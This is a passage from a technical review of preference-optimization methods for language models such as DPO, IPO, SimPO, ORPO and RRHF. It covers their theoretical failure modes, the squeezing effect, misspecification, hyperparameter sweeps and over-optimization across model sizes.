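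The second condition almost always holds. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token answers, and a preference dataset usually lists two per prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues built a small artificial task to test whether training reaches such solutions. In the task, a recurrent network chooses one of three actions at each step. They fine-tuned the network on the preferred sequence of a single pair, then continued with DPO, IPO or a version of SLiC. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, while the probability of the sequences in the pair fell. Their SLiC loss used a reference model and had no fine-tuning term, so its failure is weak evidence about how the original SLiC-HF or RRHF would behave, since both include that term.

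Raheja and Pochhi present a single formula as covering DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO, but their theorem derives only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF from it. The formula is again a function of the gap between log-ratios, so it can't fully fit ORPO and RRHF, whose fine-tuning terms depend on the chosen answer's own probability.

Raheja and Pochhi's survey helps explain why the source of the answers matters. Citing *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), they report that offline methods such as DPO and IPO are guaranteed to reach the best model only if their data have global coverage, meaning that the data adequately represent the answers of every model that training could produce. For reinforcement learning with fresh samples, the data need to cover only the best model's answers.

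### Margins with and without a limit

The researchers who proposed IPO raised a different objection to DPO, arguing that when preferences are deterministic, DPO can widen the gap without limit and so make the KL constraint ineffective. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if eight of ten people prefer the chosen answer, the best value of β times the gap is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39, and widening the gap further would increase DPO's expected loss. But most datasets record only one label per pair, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that this makes it tempting to conclude that the chosen answer wins with probability 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward, so DPO's optimal policy gives the rejected answer zero probability.

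A larger β doesn't solve the problem, because widening the gap still lowers the loss. A larger β only reduces the gap needed to reach a given loss. For example, a loss of 0.033 corresponds to a gap of 34 when β is 0.1 and 3.4 when β is 1.

The gap would grow without limit only if training never ended. With β at 1, DPO's push to widen the gap is 0.5 at the start, 0.03 at a gap of 3.4 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The push weakens so quickly that the length of training and the learning rate determine how large the gap gets.

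IPO sets a fixed target of $1/(2\lambda)$ for the gap, which is 5 when λ is 0.1, and the squared error pushes the gap back if it grows larger. This keeps the gap from growing without limit but doesn't determine the individual probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes. In the worked example, models A and B would both have zero loss if the IPO target were 3.40. *The Importance of Online Data* includes a similar three-answer case in which IPO meets its target exactly but the KL divergence has no upper bound.

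A fixed target can also be too small to correct the order. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen answer's. IPO with a target of 5 reaches zero loss after removing only half of this lead, when the rejected answer is still more probable. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the rejected answer's initial lead exceeds the target.

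RRHF's hinge ranking loss has no gradient once two responses are in the right order, so it can't widen the margin between them without limit, even if every label is deterministic. But the order may be right by only a tiny amount, so an update on another prompt can reverse it, and the gradient then returns at full strength.

The hinge loss is zero while the answers stay in order, so it also doesn't stop them from losing probability together. The fine-tuning term protects only the best answer, which left the other five in Yuan and colleagues' experiments unprotected.

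### The squeezing effect

Proposition 1 shows that bad solutions exist, but not why training would move toward them. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer an explanation they call the squeezing effect, which describes how lowering one token's probability during training affects all the other tokens.

A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. When a gradient step pushes one token down, the effect develops as follows:

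1. The step lowers that token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to the token's current probability. The most probable token gets the largest increase.
2. Exponentiation turns this increase into a large gain for a token that already dominates.
3. The sum of the exponentiated logits grows, and dividing by the larger sum lowers the probabilities of tokens whose logits rose only a little.
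4. Repeated steps concentrate more and more probability on the leading token.

The table applies one deliberately large step, with a learning rate of 1, to a distribution over four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.893 | 0.748 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.068 | 0.155 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing D down lowers its probability by only 0.008, but raises A's by 0.093. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which training didn't target. B loses almost half its probability, even if it is the token people prefer. Pushing down the common token A instead raises the probability of all the others.

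Ren and Sutherland prove for logistic regression, a simple model with one prediction per input, that the target token always loses probability and the most probable of the other tokens always gains. They also describe, but do not prove, a trend for the effect to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens and when the target is improbable to begin with. Rejected answers written by people or other models are often improbable under the model being trained, so off-policy data should make DPO less stable than on-policy data.

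DPO pushes the chosen answer up at the same time. If both answers are one token long, the two updates act on the same distribution and their side effects on other tokens cancel, so DPO would not reach model A by adjusting three independent scores. In longer answers, the text before each token differs once the two answers diverge, so the side effects no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the full case is more complicated and leave a detailed analysis to future work. Nearly all the answers they tracked became less probable during DPO, which agrees with the theory.

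The theory also led to a surprising remedy, which is to fine-tune on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable when DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland compared a model trained this way with one fine-tuned on the chosen answers alone. Before DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred the first model's answers in 47 percent of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it preferred them in 69 percent. With Claude as judge, the share rose from 47 to 60 percent. The other answers also lost probability more slowly in the first model, as the theory predicts. The extra fine-tuning may have helped in other ways too, so the win rates alone don't confirm the mechanism.

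Later researchers agree more about the effect than about its cause. *SPS* (2026) describes the same concentration of probability in reinforcement learning and also attributes it to softmax normalization. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the curvature of the loss surface. Ordinary training reduces errors fastest along steep directions, and a reversed gradient increases them fastest along those same directions. In a simple quadratic model, an error that shrinks by 10 percent per step falls to 0.5 percent of its original size after fifty steps, while one that grows by 10 percent per step becomes 117 times larger. The paper proposes an optimizer that favors flatter regions as a remedy.

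*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes instability in preference training to easy negatives, rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO weakens its gradient on such pairs, but often not enough. If this is right, one badly controlled part of the gradient causes the instability, and developers could fix it without giving up preference training.

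Some evidence favors DPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) compared gradients during training with the end points that training reached. DPO's full gradient stayed aligned with these end points, much as in supervised learning, while PPO's showed no stable alignment. DPO training can therefore move in a consistent direction, but the resulting model may still give the chosen answers less often.

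RRHF also lowers the probability of misplaced answers. In the mathematics experiments with LLaMA, accuracy recovered once the researchers blocked this downward push, which is consistent with squeezing. RRHF's fine-tuning term counteracts squeezing by raising the probability of the best answer at every step, but it doesn't remove the cause.

### When the model or the preferences don't fit

DPO's derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that under this assumption, with unlimited data and perfect optimization, DPO and RLHF both reach the best possible result. Real models have far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others.

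An estimator is misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of models it can choose from. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) that when DPO is misspecified, it picks, from the reward functions the model can express, the one that best predicts the recorded preferences. Each pair of answers counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so two datasets that reflect the same human preferences can produce different models.

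They demonstrate this with three answers whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The model has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the best, middle and worst answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. θ starts at 0, so all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. If almost all comparisons are between the middle and worst answers, DPO raises θ to make the middle answer more probable, which also makes the best answer less probable. With β at 2, θ settles near 0.5 and the average reward falls to 1.88. If most comparisons are instead between the best and middle answers, θ becomes negative and the average reward rises to about 2.09.

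The labels in this example are generated from the true rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, and the amount of data is unlimited, so neither biased labels nor a shortage of data causes the failure. The reference model gives every answer a probability of one third, so the failure occurs even with good coverage. RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise the average reward in both cases. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis applies when β is large and the model stays near its reference, so it may not describe runs in which the model moves far from it.

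Plain fine-tuning is no safer in this example. The best answer would almost never appear among the preferred answers in the first dataset, and fine-tuning the same one-parameter model on those answers would lower the average reward to about 1.86. The example is evidence that DPO is sensitive to the composition of its data, but not that it is more sensitive than fine-tuning.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds adjustable variables to the loss to compensate for what the model can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.37 percent before training, 27.06 percent after DPO and 39.26 percent after AuxDPO. The improvement fits their explanation, though the extra variables could also help for other reasons.

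A larger model would reduce this problem, but *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another that extra size would not reduce. DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single score. Suppose 73 percent of people prefer A to B and 73 percent prefer B to C. Each preference corresponds to a score difference of about 1, so A must lead C by about 2, which predicts that 88 percent of people prefer A to C. If only 73 percent do, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the majority preferences consistently rank A above B and B above C.

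Wills and colleagues measure such mismatches with triangle-curl. For any three answers, they add the log-odds of preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The Bradley-Terry model requires this sum to be zero, but in this example it is about 1. Preferences pooled from people with different tastes can easily violate the requirement. Triangle-curl is the average square of these sums. Under some further assumptions, Wills and colleagues prove that it sets a lower limit on the gap between DPO's loss and the best achievable value, whatever the size of the model.

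They also prove that if DPO's average loss is within ε of the best possible value, the model's accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the best possible accuracy. The guarantee is loose, since an excess loss of 0.02 still allows accuracy to be 20 percentage points below the best possible. Accuracy here means how often training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. Wills and colleagues stress that both answers may still lose probability, so the guarantee would hold for model A as well.

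Plain fine-tuning avoids this problem because it makes no assumption about how people compare answers. RRHF mostly avoids it too, since it uses only the order of the rewards. If the rewards come from a reward model, however, that model has already reduced people's preferences to single scores, which may not represent them accurately.

### Guarantees for plain fine-tuning

If $p$ is the distribution of training answers to a prompt, the average fine-tuning loss is

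$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy of the training answers, doesn't depend on the model. Any reduction in the average loss therefore brings the model closer to the training distribution, and the only minimum is an exact match. DPO has no equivalent guarantee, because its loss can fall as the model moves away from every answer in the data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds a contrast in optimization. Gradient descent on a well-defined loss has established convergence guarantees, while many methods that push probabilities down simply reverse the sign of the learning rate and have no such assurance.

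The guarantee covers only how closely the model matches the training data, so a model fine-tuned on poor answers becomes better at producing poor answers. Occasional failures also raise the loss only slightly. A model that matches the training distribution 90 percent of the time and writes nonsense the other 10 percent has a loss only about 0.11 above the minimum.

Fine-tuning also affects answers other than its targets. Ren and Sutherland found that rejected answers and paraphrases became slightly more probable at first, then less probable as training continued. Good answers to other questions in the training set kept gaining probability, even on prompts where they didn't belong. They suggest this could explain some hallucinations, because the model may answer one question with material from another.

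Several assumptions behind these results fail in real training. The convergence guarantees are strongest for convex losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. The fine-tuning formula uses the full distribution of good answers, but a dataset may contain only one answer per prompt, and matching it exactly means memorizing it. Ren and Sutherland's analysis assumes that the influence of one training example on others stays relatively stable. They checked this in some models but can't guarantee it in all.

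The results about minima also describe models trained until the loss can fall no further. Developers usually stop after a few passes over the data, so the learning rate, β and the length of training determine how far a model moves toward these minima. With a low enough learning rate, a short DPO run ends close to the reference model even if the loss has much worse minima further away.

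## Hyperparameter sweeps at a fixed model size

In a hyperparameter sweep, researchers train the same model many times with different learning rates, values of β and training lengths to measure how much these settings matter. The best score shows what a method can achieve. The share of settings that come close to that score, the workable range, shows how little the method depends on careful tuning. Researchers usually publish the best score but not the workable range.

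### More than 3,500 runs on a small model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tested seventeen alignment algorithms on Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, in more than 3,500 training runs. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and continuing dialogues from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. For each algorithm, they tried three values of each of three hyperparameters, which makes 27 combinations. All the algorithms shared two of the hyperparameters, the learning rate ($10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$) and the weight of a KL penalty in the reward (0.05, 0.1 or 0.3). The third depended on the algorithm.

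They selected the best runs by reward and by word overlap with reference texts. Two judge models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then compared these runs' answers to 200 prompts with those of the fine-tuned starting model. The table gives win rates in percent for some methods.

| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
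| DPO | 62 | 69 | 67 | 69 |
| IPO | 66 | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| SLiC | 48 | 48 | 49 | 52 |
| EXO | 48 | 51 | 43 | 48 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64 | 68 | 52 | 58 |

DPO beat the starting model in all four comparisons. IPO did as well as DPO on summaries but no better than the starting model on dialogue. SLiC and EXO (Exact Preference Optimization, which uses an anchor distribution to limit drift) barely improved on the starting model in any comparison, even at their best settings. SLiC was more consistent than DPO and IPO, but it consistently gave little or no improvement. Its four results lie within 4 points of each other, compared with 7 for DPO and 21 for IPO.

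Best-of-N cloning, which trains the model to imitate the best of its own sampled answers, is the closest of these methods to plain fine-tuning. It matched DPO on summaries, trailed it by 11 to 15 points on dialogue, and beat SLiC and EXO in every comparison. A ranking loss can therefore do worse than imitating well-chosen answers, even after a hyperparameter sweep.

### How far to trust these win rates

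With 200 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain most of the results between 43 and 57. The judge's accuracy, which Spangher and colleagues put at 70 percent, is a larger problem. If its errors were random, a model that was better in every comparison would score only 70, and one that was better in 60 percent of them would score 54. DPO's 69 would then mean it was better than the starting model in nearly every comparison, which is hard to believe. The judge's errors probably favor the trained models systematically.

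Some runs also collapsed into repetitive output that still earned a high reward. One published sample consists almost entirely of the word fragment "increa". Spangher and colleagues warn about this and advise considering rewards and win rates together.

The version of DPO in this sweep differs from the standard one in two respects. It collects new preferences during training, which should make it more stable. It also has a "regularization weight", the third hyperparameter in the sweep, whose best value on the summaries was 0. In the standard loss, a β of 0 would make the loss constant and the model would learn nothing, so this weight must be something other than β. The sweep is therefore weak evidence of how sensitive standard DPO is to β.

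The most important omission for robustness is how win rates varied across the grid. Spangher and colleagues list only the best setting for each algorithm, so DPO might have done well in twenty of its 27 combinations or in only one. DPO's best learning rate was $10^{-7}$ in all three of their setups, the lowest value in the grid, so an even lower rate might have been better. Several algorithms did best at $5\times10^{-7}$, which is not among the three values in the described grid, so the actual search evidently differed somewhat from the description.

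Spangher and colleagues conclude that small updates help and that a weak KL penalty often works best. They suggest that a developer can limit the size of each step or hold the model near its starting point, but that doing both may restrict it too much.

### A separate fine-tuning stage

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) ran a denser search on eight methods in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tried at least six values of β for each method and, in most cases, several learning rates, using about 651 GPU-days in total.

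ORPO and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) needed changes before they could be compared with the other methods. Both add a fine-tuning term to a preference term and train a base model in one stage. ASFT's preference term raises the probability of the chosen answer and separately lowers that of the rejected answer. To test whether a separate fine-tuning stage would work better, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in three ways and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

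| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, both terms | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Fine-tuning first, then both terms | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuning first, then the preference term alone | 24.1 | 16.4 |

This experiment also compares DPO with plain fine-tuning on the same data, which most published tables do not. Plain fine-tuning on the chosen UltraFeedback answers scored 6.7 percent, and DPO, starting from that model and using the same pairs, scored 23.4 percent. Training on the preferences clearly added something beyond one pass of fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned model had one learning rate and one pass over the data, while Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the ranking methods and trained them for a further pass.

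The third row is hard to reconcile with the theory that the fine-tuning term keeps probabilities from collapsing, because dropping that term raised ORPO's win rate by 10.7 points. The preference terms of ORPO and ASFT already contain the log-probability of the chosen answer, which may make the separate fine-tuning term redundant. RRHF's ranking loss lacks this safeguard, so RRHF may still need its fine-tuning term. The search may also have disadvantaged the combined loss, because ORPO with both terms did best at the highest learning rate available in that stage.

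The separate fine-tuning stage doesn't need much data. When Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned on only 10 percent of UltraChat, about 20,800 dialogues, the ranking methods still reached at least 95 percent of the scores they got with the full dataset.

### Adding β to ORPO and ASFT

Neither ORPO nor ASFT originally had a β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying the log-odds of each answer by β before applying the logistic function. Setting β to 1 gives the original preference term.

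The next sweep kept the best learning rate found at β = 1 and varied only β. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, tuning β raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, with a smaller Llama model, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. ASFT's best β on the summaries was 0.001, compared with an implicit value of 1 in the original method.

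A method with no β can look simple to tune because its designers fixed an influential setting in advance. RRHF's equal weighting of its two terms is one such setting.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

After this tuning, most differences between methods shrank, but one pattern remained. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. ASFT and three DPO variants (APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO) are pointwise losses, which push each answer's score toward its own target.

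The four pairwise methods reached win rates of 19.0 to 21.5 percent with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions. The four pointwise methods reached 13.5 to 17.3 percent, and the fine-tuned starting model scored 2.6 percent. The observed division was the most extreme of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. The two groups were also separated with Mistral 7B, but results were mixed with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

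Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged the three best settings for each method. With the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise average on AlpacaEval 2 was higher than every pointwise average, so the pairwise advantage doesn't come from one lucky setting per method. This is some evidence about how wide a range of settings works, but it covers only the best three for each method.

If the scores of both answers to a prompt rise or fall by the same amount, a pointwise loss changes but a pairwise loss doesn't. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to shift the general level of scores for each prompt, leaving less for pairs that are still in the wrong order. The model has enough capacity for both on very easy tasks and too little for either on very hard ones, so the gap should appear mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

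The DPO loss doesn't change when the log-probabilities of both answers shift by the same amount, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Pairwise losses still led to better answers in these experiments. Evidently, a loss can have bad minima that well-tuned training doesn't reach, or it can lower the probability of the recorded answers without making the model's own answers worse.

### Why β and the learning rate interact

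Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to this gap is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

β appears twice. Inside the logistic function, it sets how wide the gap must become before the push to widen it fades. In front, it scales the push itself. At the start of training the gap is 0 and the push is $\beta/2$, or 0.05 when β is 0.1 and 0.0005 when β is 0.001. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), halving β therefore halves the first step, exactly as halving the learning rate would.

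Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, varied β at a fixed learning rate on Qwen3-4B with HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, using five seeds for each main setting. Initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2 percent over a twentyfold range. The final KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at a β of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. At much smaller values of β, the model hardly changed.

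To explain this shape, Kruzhilov assumes that training effectively stops once the push falls below some threshold $\tau$, which stands for noise, a shrinking learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau$ and solving gives the gap at which training stops:

$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right),\qquad \beta>2\tau.$$

If β is below $2\tau$, the initial push is too weak to move the model. The gap is widest when β is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks beyond that. In the HelpSteer3 runs, $\tau$ was about 0.0006, so the formula predicts no movement when β is below 0.0012 and the widest gap when β is near 0.0028. The predicted gap is about 60 percent of its maximum at a β of 0.01 and about 11 percent at 0.1.

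A smaller β doesn't always let the model move further from its reference, because a run of fixed length may end well before it reaches the solution that minimizes the loss. Someone who sweeps β at a single learning rate changes both the strength of the constraint and the speed of learning, and may blame the weak constraint for a poor result that slow learning caused.

The loss is also a poor guide to the right β, because runs with different values of β can reach the same loss at very different gaps. Kruzhilov compared two runs on UltraFeedback, one with a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other with a β of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 points.

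Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients and so hide much of this effect. Kruzhilov still saw it under AdamW at very small β. The main sweeps used SGD on models with up to 4 billion parameters and trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, so the thresholds above won't apply to other setups.

Kruzhilov divides the loss by β and subtracts a constant, which leaves the best solution unchanged but stops β from scaling the update steps. With SGD and a matching change in the learning rate, training follows almost the same path as before. The new form makes tuning clearer but doesn't guarantee a better model. Plain fine-tuning has no β, so it avoids this interaction with the learning rate.

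### SimPO's settings and the limits of a search

For SimPO, Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a margin γ of 0.5 to 1.5, though not all of their own best settings fall within these ranges. Dividing γ by β gives the required lead of the preferred response over the rejected one in average log-probability per token.

| Starting model | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
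| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | $3\times10^{-7}$ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | $6\times10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | $1\times10^{-6}$ |

The required lead varies almost sevenfold between the two Mistral models. The effect of γ also depends on the model. Setting γ to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5 to 16.8 percent for Mistral-Base, but only from 32.1 to 30.9 percent for Mistral-Instruct. As Meng and colleagues raised γ, SimPO's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while its win rate rose and then fell. Held-out ranking accuracy is therefore an unreliable way to choose γ.

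The next table lists the β that worked best for each method in Gorbatovski and colleagues' search. The models are similar in size, but the first two were trained on UltraFeedback and the third on math problems.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B, math | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 33 |
| IPO | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 |
| SimPO | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 20 |
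| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 700 |
| ASFT | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |

On the same data, the best β changed by a factor of three at most, but on math, SimPO needed a β eight times the top of its recommended range. The workable range may still be wide despite these shifts, because the best point on a nearly flat curve can move a long way by chance. ORPO's curve may well be flat at the low end, because Adam cancels most of the scaling that a small β causes. Even so, a published β may not work on a new task.

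The two groups' results for IPO show that a search can miss a method's best settings. Both groups fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then trained it on UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 11.8 percent for IPO and 21.5 percent for SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues reported 24.5 percent for IPO, the highest score in their comparison and ahead of SimPO. Meng and colleagues tried no value below 0.01 for the coefficient that sets IPO's target gap, while the other group's best value was 0.001, which makes the gap ten times wider. The groups also used different decoding settings, but those are unlikely to explain a doubled score. In the table, DPO's best values for Llama and Mistral were also below 0.01, the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried, so their DPO baseline may have been too weak as well.

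A setting that works well for chat can hurt performance on other tasks. Meng and colleagues tuned RRHF over four weights for its fine-tuning term (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10). RRHF improved Mistral-Base on chat benchmarks but lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 28.13 percent to 4.78 percent. Accuracy fell to 21.76 percent with DPO and rose to 42.15 percent with ORPO. RRHF lowered the accuracy of Mistral-Instruct, which had already had extensive instruction tuning, by less than 3 points.

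### The missing half of the comparison

None of these four sweeps varied the settings of plain fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned their base models for one epoch at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, and Gorbatovski and colleagues used one epoch at $6\times10^{-6}$. Spangher and colleagues started every run on a task from the same fine-tuned model, and Kruzhilov compared only versions of DPO. The results therefore show how carefully ranking methods must be tuned, but not whether plain fine-tuning requires less careful tuning.

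The two Mistral experiments allow a rough check. The groups' learning rates for fine-tuning on UltraChat differed by a factor of more than three, and the models scored 8.4 and 6.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2. This 1.5-point difference is small compared with IPO's difference of 12.7 points. It is consistent with fine-tuning being less sensitive to hyperparameters, but scores below 10 percent can't fall much further, and neither group tried a second epoch. Two learning rates are also too few to show where fine-tuning starts to fail.

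Ranking methods needed much lower learning rates than fine-tuning in these experiments. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best rates for ranking methods lay between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, at most a sixth of their fine-tuning rate. At such low rates, reducing the rate further had no consistent effect. DPO on the Llama models got steadily worse as the rate fell from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$, while Mistral did best at $3\times10^{-7}$ and Spangher and colleagues' online version did best at $10^{-7}$.

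Yuan and colleagues trained RRHF at $2\times10^{-5}$, their default learning rate for fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues used the same rate for fine-tuning but searched RRHF only between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, at least twenty times lower. Their comparison therefore didn't test RRHF at the learning rate that earned it a reputation for easy tuning.

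## Experiments that vary model size

Choosing a method and its settings on a small model takes less compute than choosing them on a larger one, but the choice carries over only if the best method and its workable settings stay the same as the model grows. Experiments published between 2024 and 2026 give reason to doubt that they do, although none of them included RRHF.

### Over-optimization in the Pythia models

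In the 2024 paper that contains Proposition 1, Rafailov and colleagues also measured how far ranking methods can move a model from its reference before its answers get worse. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They gave each model plain fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, then trained it for one epoch with DPO, IPO or SLiC on 92,000 ranked pairs. They tried seven values of β for each loss and size, 63 combinations in all. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

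For all three losses, the win rate rose as the model moved away from its reference, peaked and then fell. When the constraint was weak, the largest model usually did best after only a quarter of the epoch. After that, the KL divergence kept growing while the summaries got worse. The model had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated examples can't be the cause.

The win rates followed a formula that researchers had already used for reinforcement learning,

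$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the setup. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The hump is therefore better established than its exact shape.

The smallest model had the lowest win rates. At the same β, it moved much further from its reference model than the larger models did, and it began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none with IPO. A β that limits over-optimization in a large model can therefore be too low for a small one.

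All runs used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, so the experiment doesn't show whether slower training would have helped the smallest model. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large for comparing neighbouring values of β. The hump is more reliable because it appeared with every loss, and again when Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on the Helpful and Harmless dataset with DPO and SLiC.

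The results suggest that smaller models are easier to over-optimize with a ranking loss. They don't show whether plain fine-tuning also becomes less stable as models shrink, because the experiments didn't continue it alongside the ranking runs. With DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy on held-out pairs had much relation to the win rate. In supervised training, by contrast, a lower loss usually goes with better performance, so developers can more easily tell when to stop.

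### Why reinforcement learning gave a different result

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a much weaker effect of model size in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which is also the source of the formula for the hump. They trained GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a separate reward model and used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. The larger language model started out better and gained less from training. But quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both language models, and the smaller reward model overestimated their quality by almost the same amount.

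The reward model may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while varying the size of the language model. In DPO, the language model's own log-ratios serve as the reward, so a smaller language model also means a smaller reward model. When Gao and colleagues varied the reward model instead, larger ones led to better final quality. If this explanation is right, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model failed early because its rewards were a poor measure of summary quality. No one has tested this directly, and the two groups also used different models and tasks.

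### Length as a shortcut for small models

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how much the models had learned to favor summaries for their length. For each trained model, they fitted a straight line predicting the log-ratio from length, using summaries the model wrote. If length explains most of the variation in the log-ratio, the model has largely learned to prefer longer (or shorter) summaries.

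Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and it also explained more in runs that stayed close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, learns the simplest pattern that separates chosen from rejected answers. Length is often such a pattern in human preference data.

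Adding a length correction to the loss for the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate, but over-optimization remained and may have become worse. The model must therefore have been exploiting other patterns as well as length.

### Equal data budgets from 1 to 8 billion parameters

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared plain fine-tuning with DPO on the same number of training examples. It tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion on summarization, helpful dialogue, following precise instructions and school mathematics. Training sets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the share of fine-tuning data in them ranged from 0 to 100%.

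In the Llama models, plain fine-tuning improved with more data at every size. DPO applied directly to the base model did little or nothing for the smaller models. In the larger ones, it eventually improved summarization and instruction following, but mathematics only modestly. Fine-tuning a base model was therefore more robust to model size than applying DPO to it.

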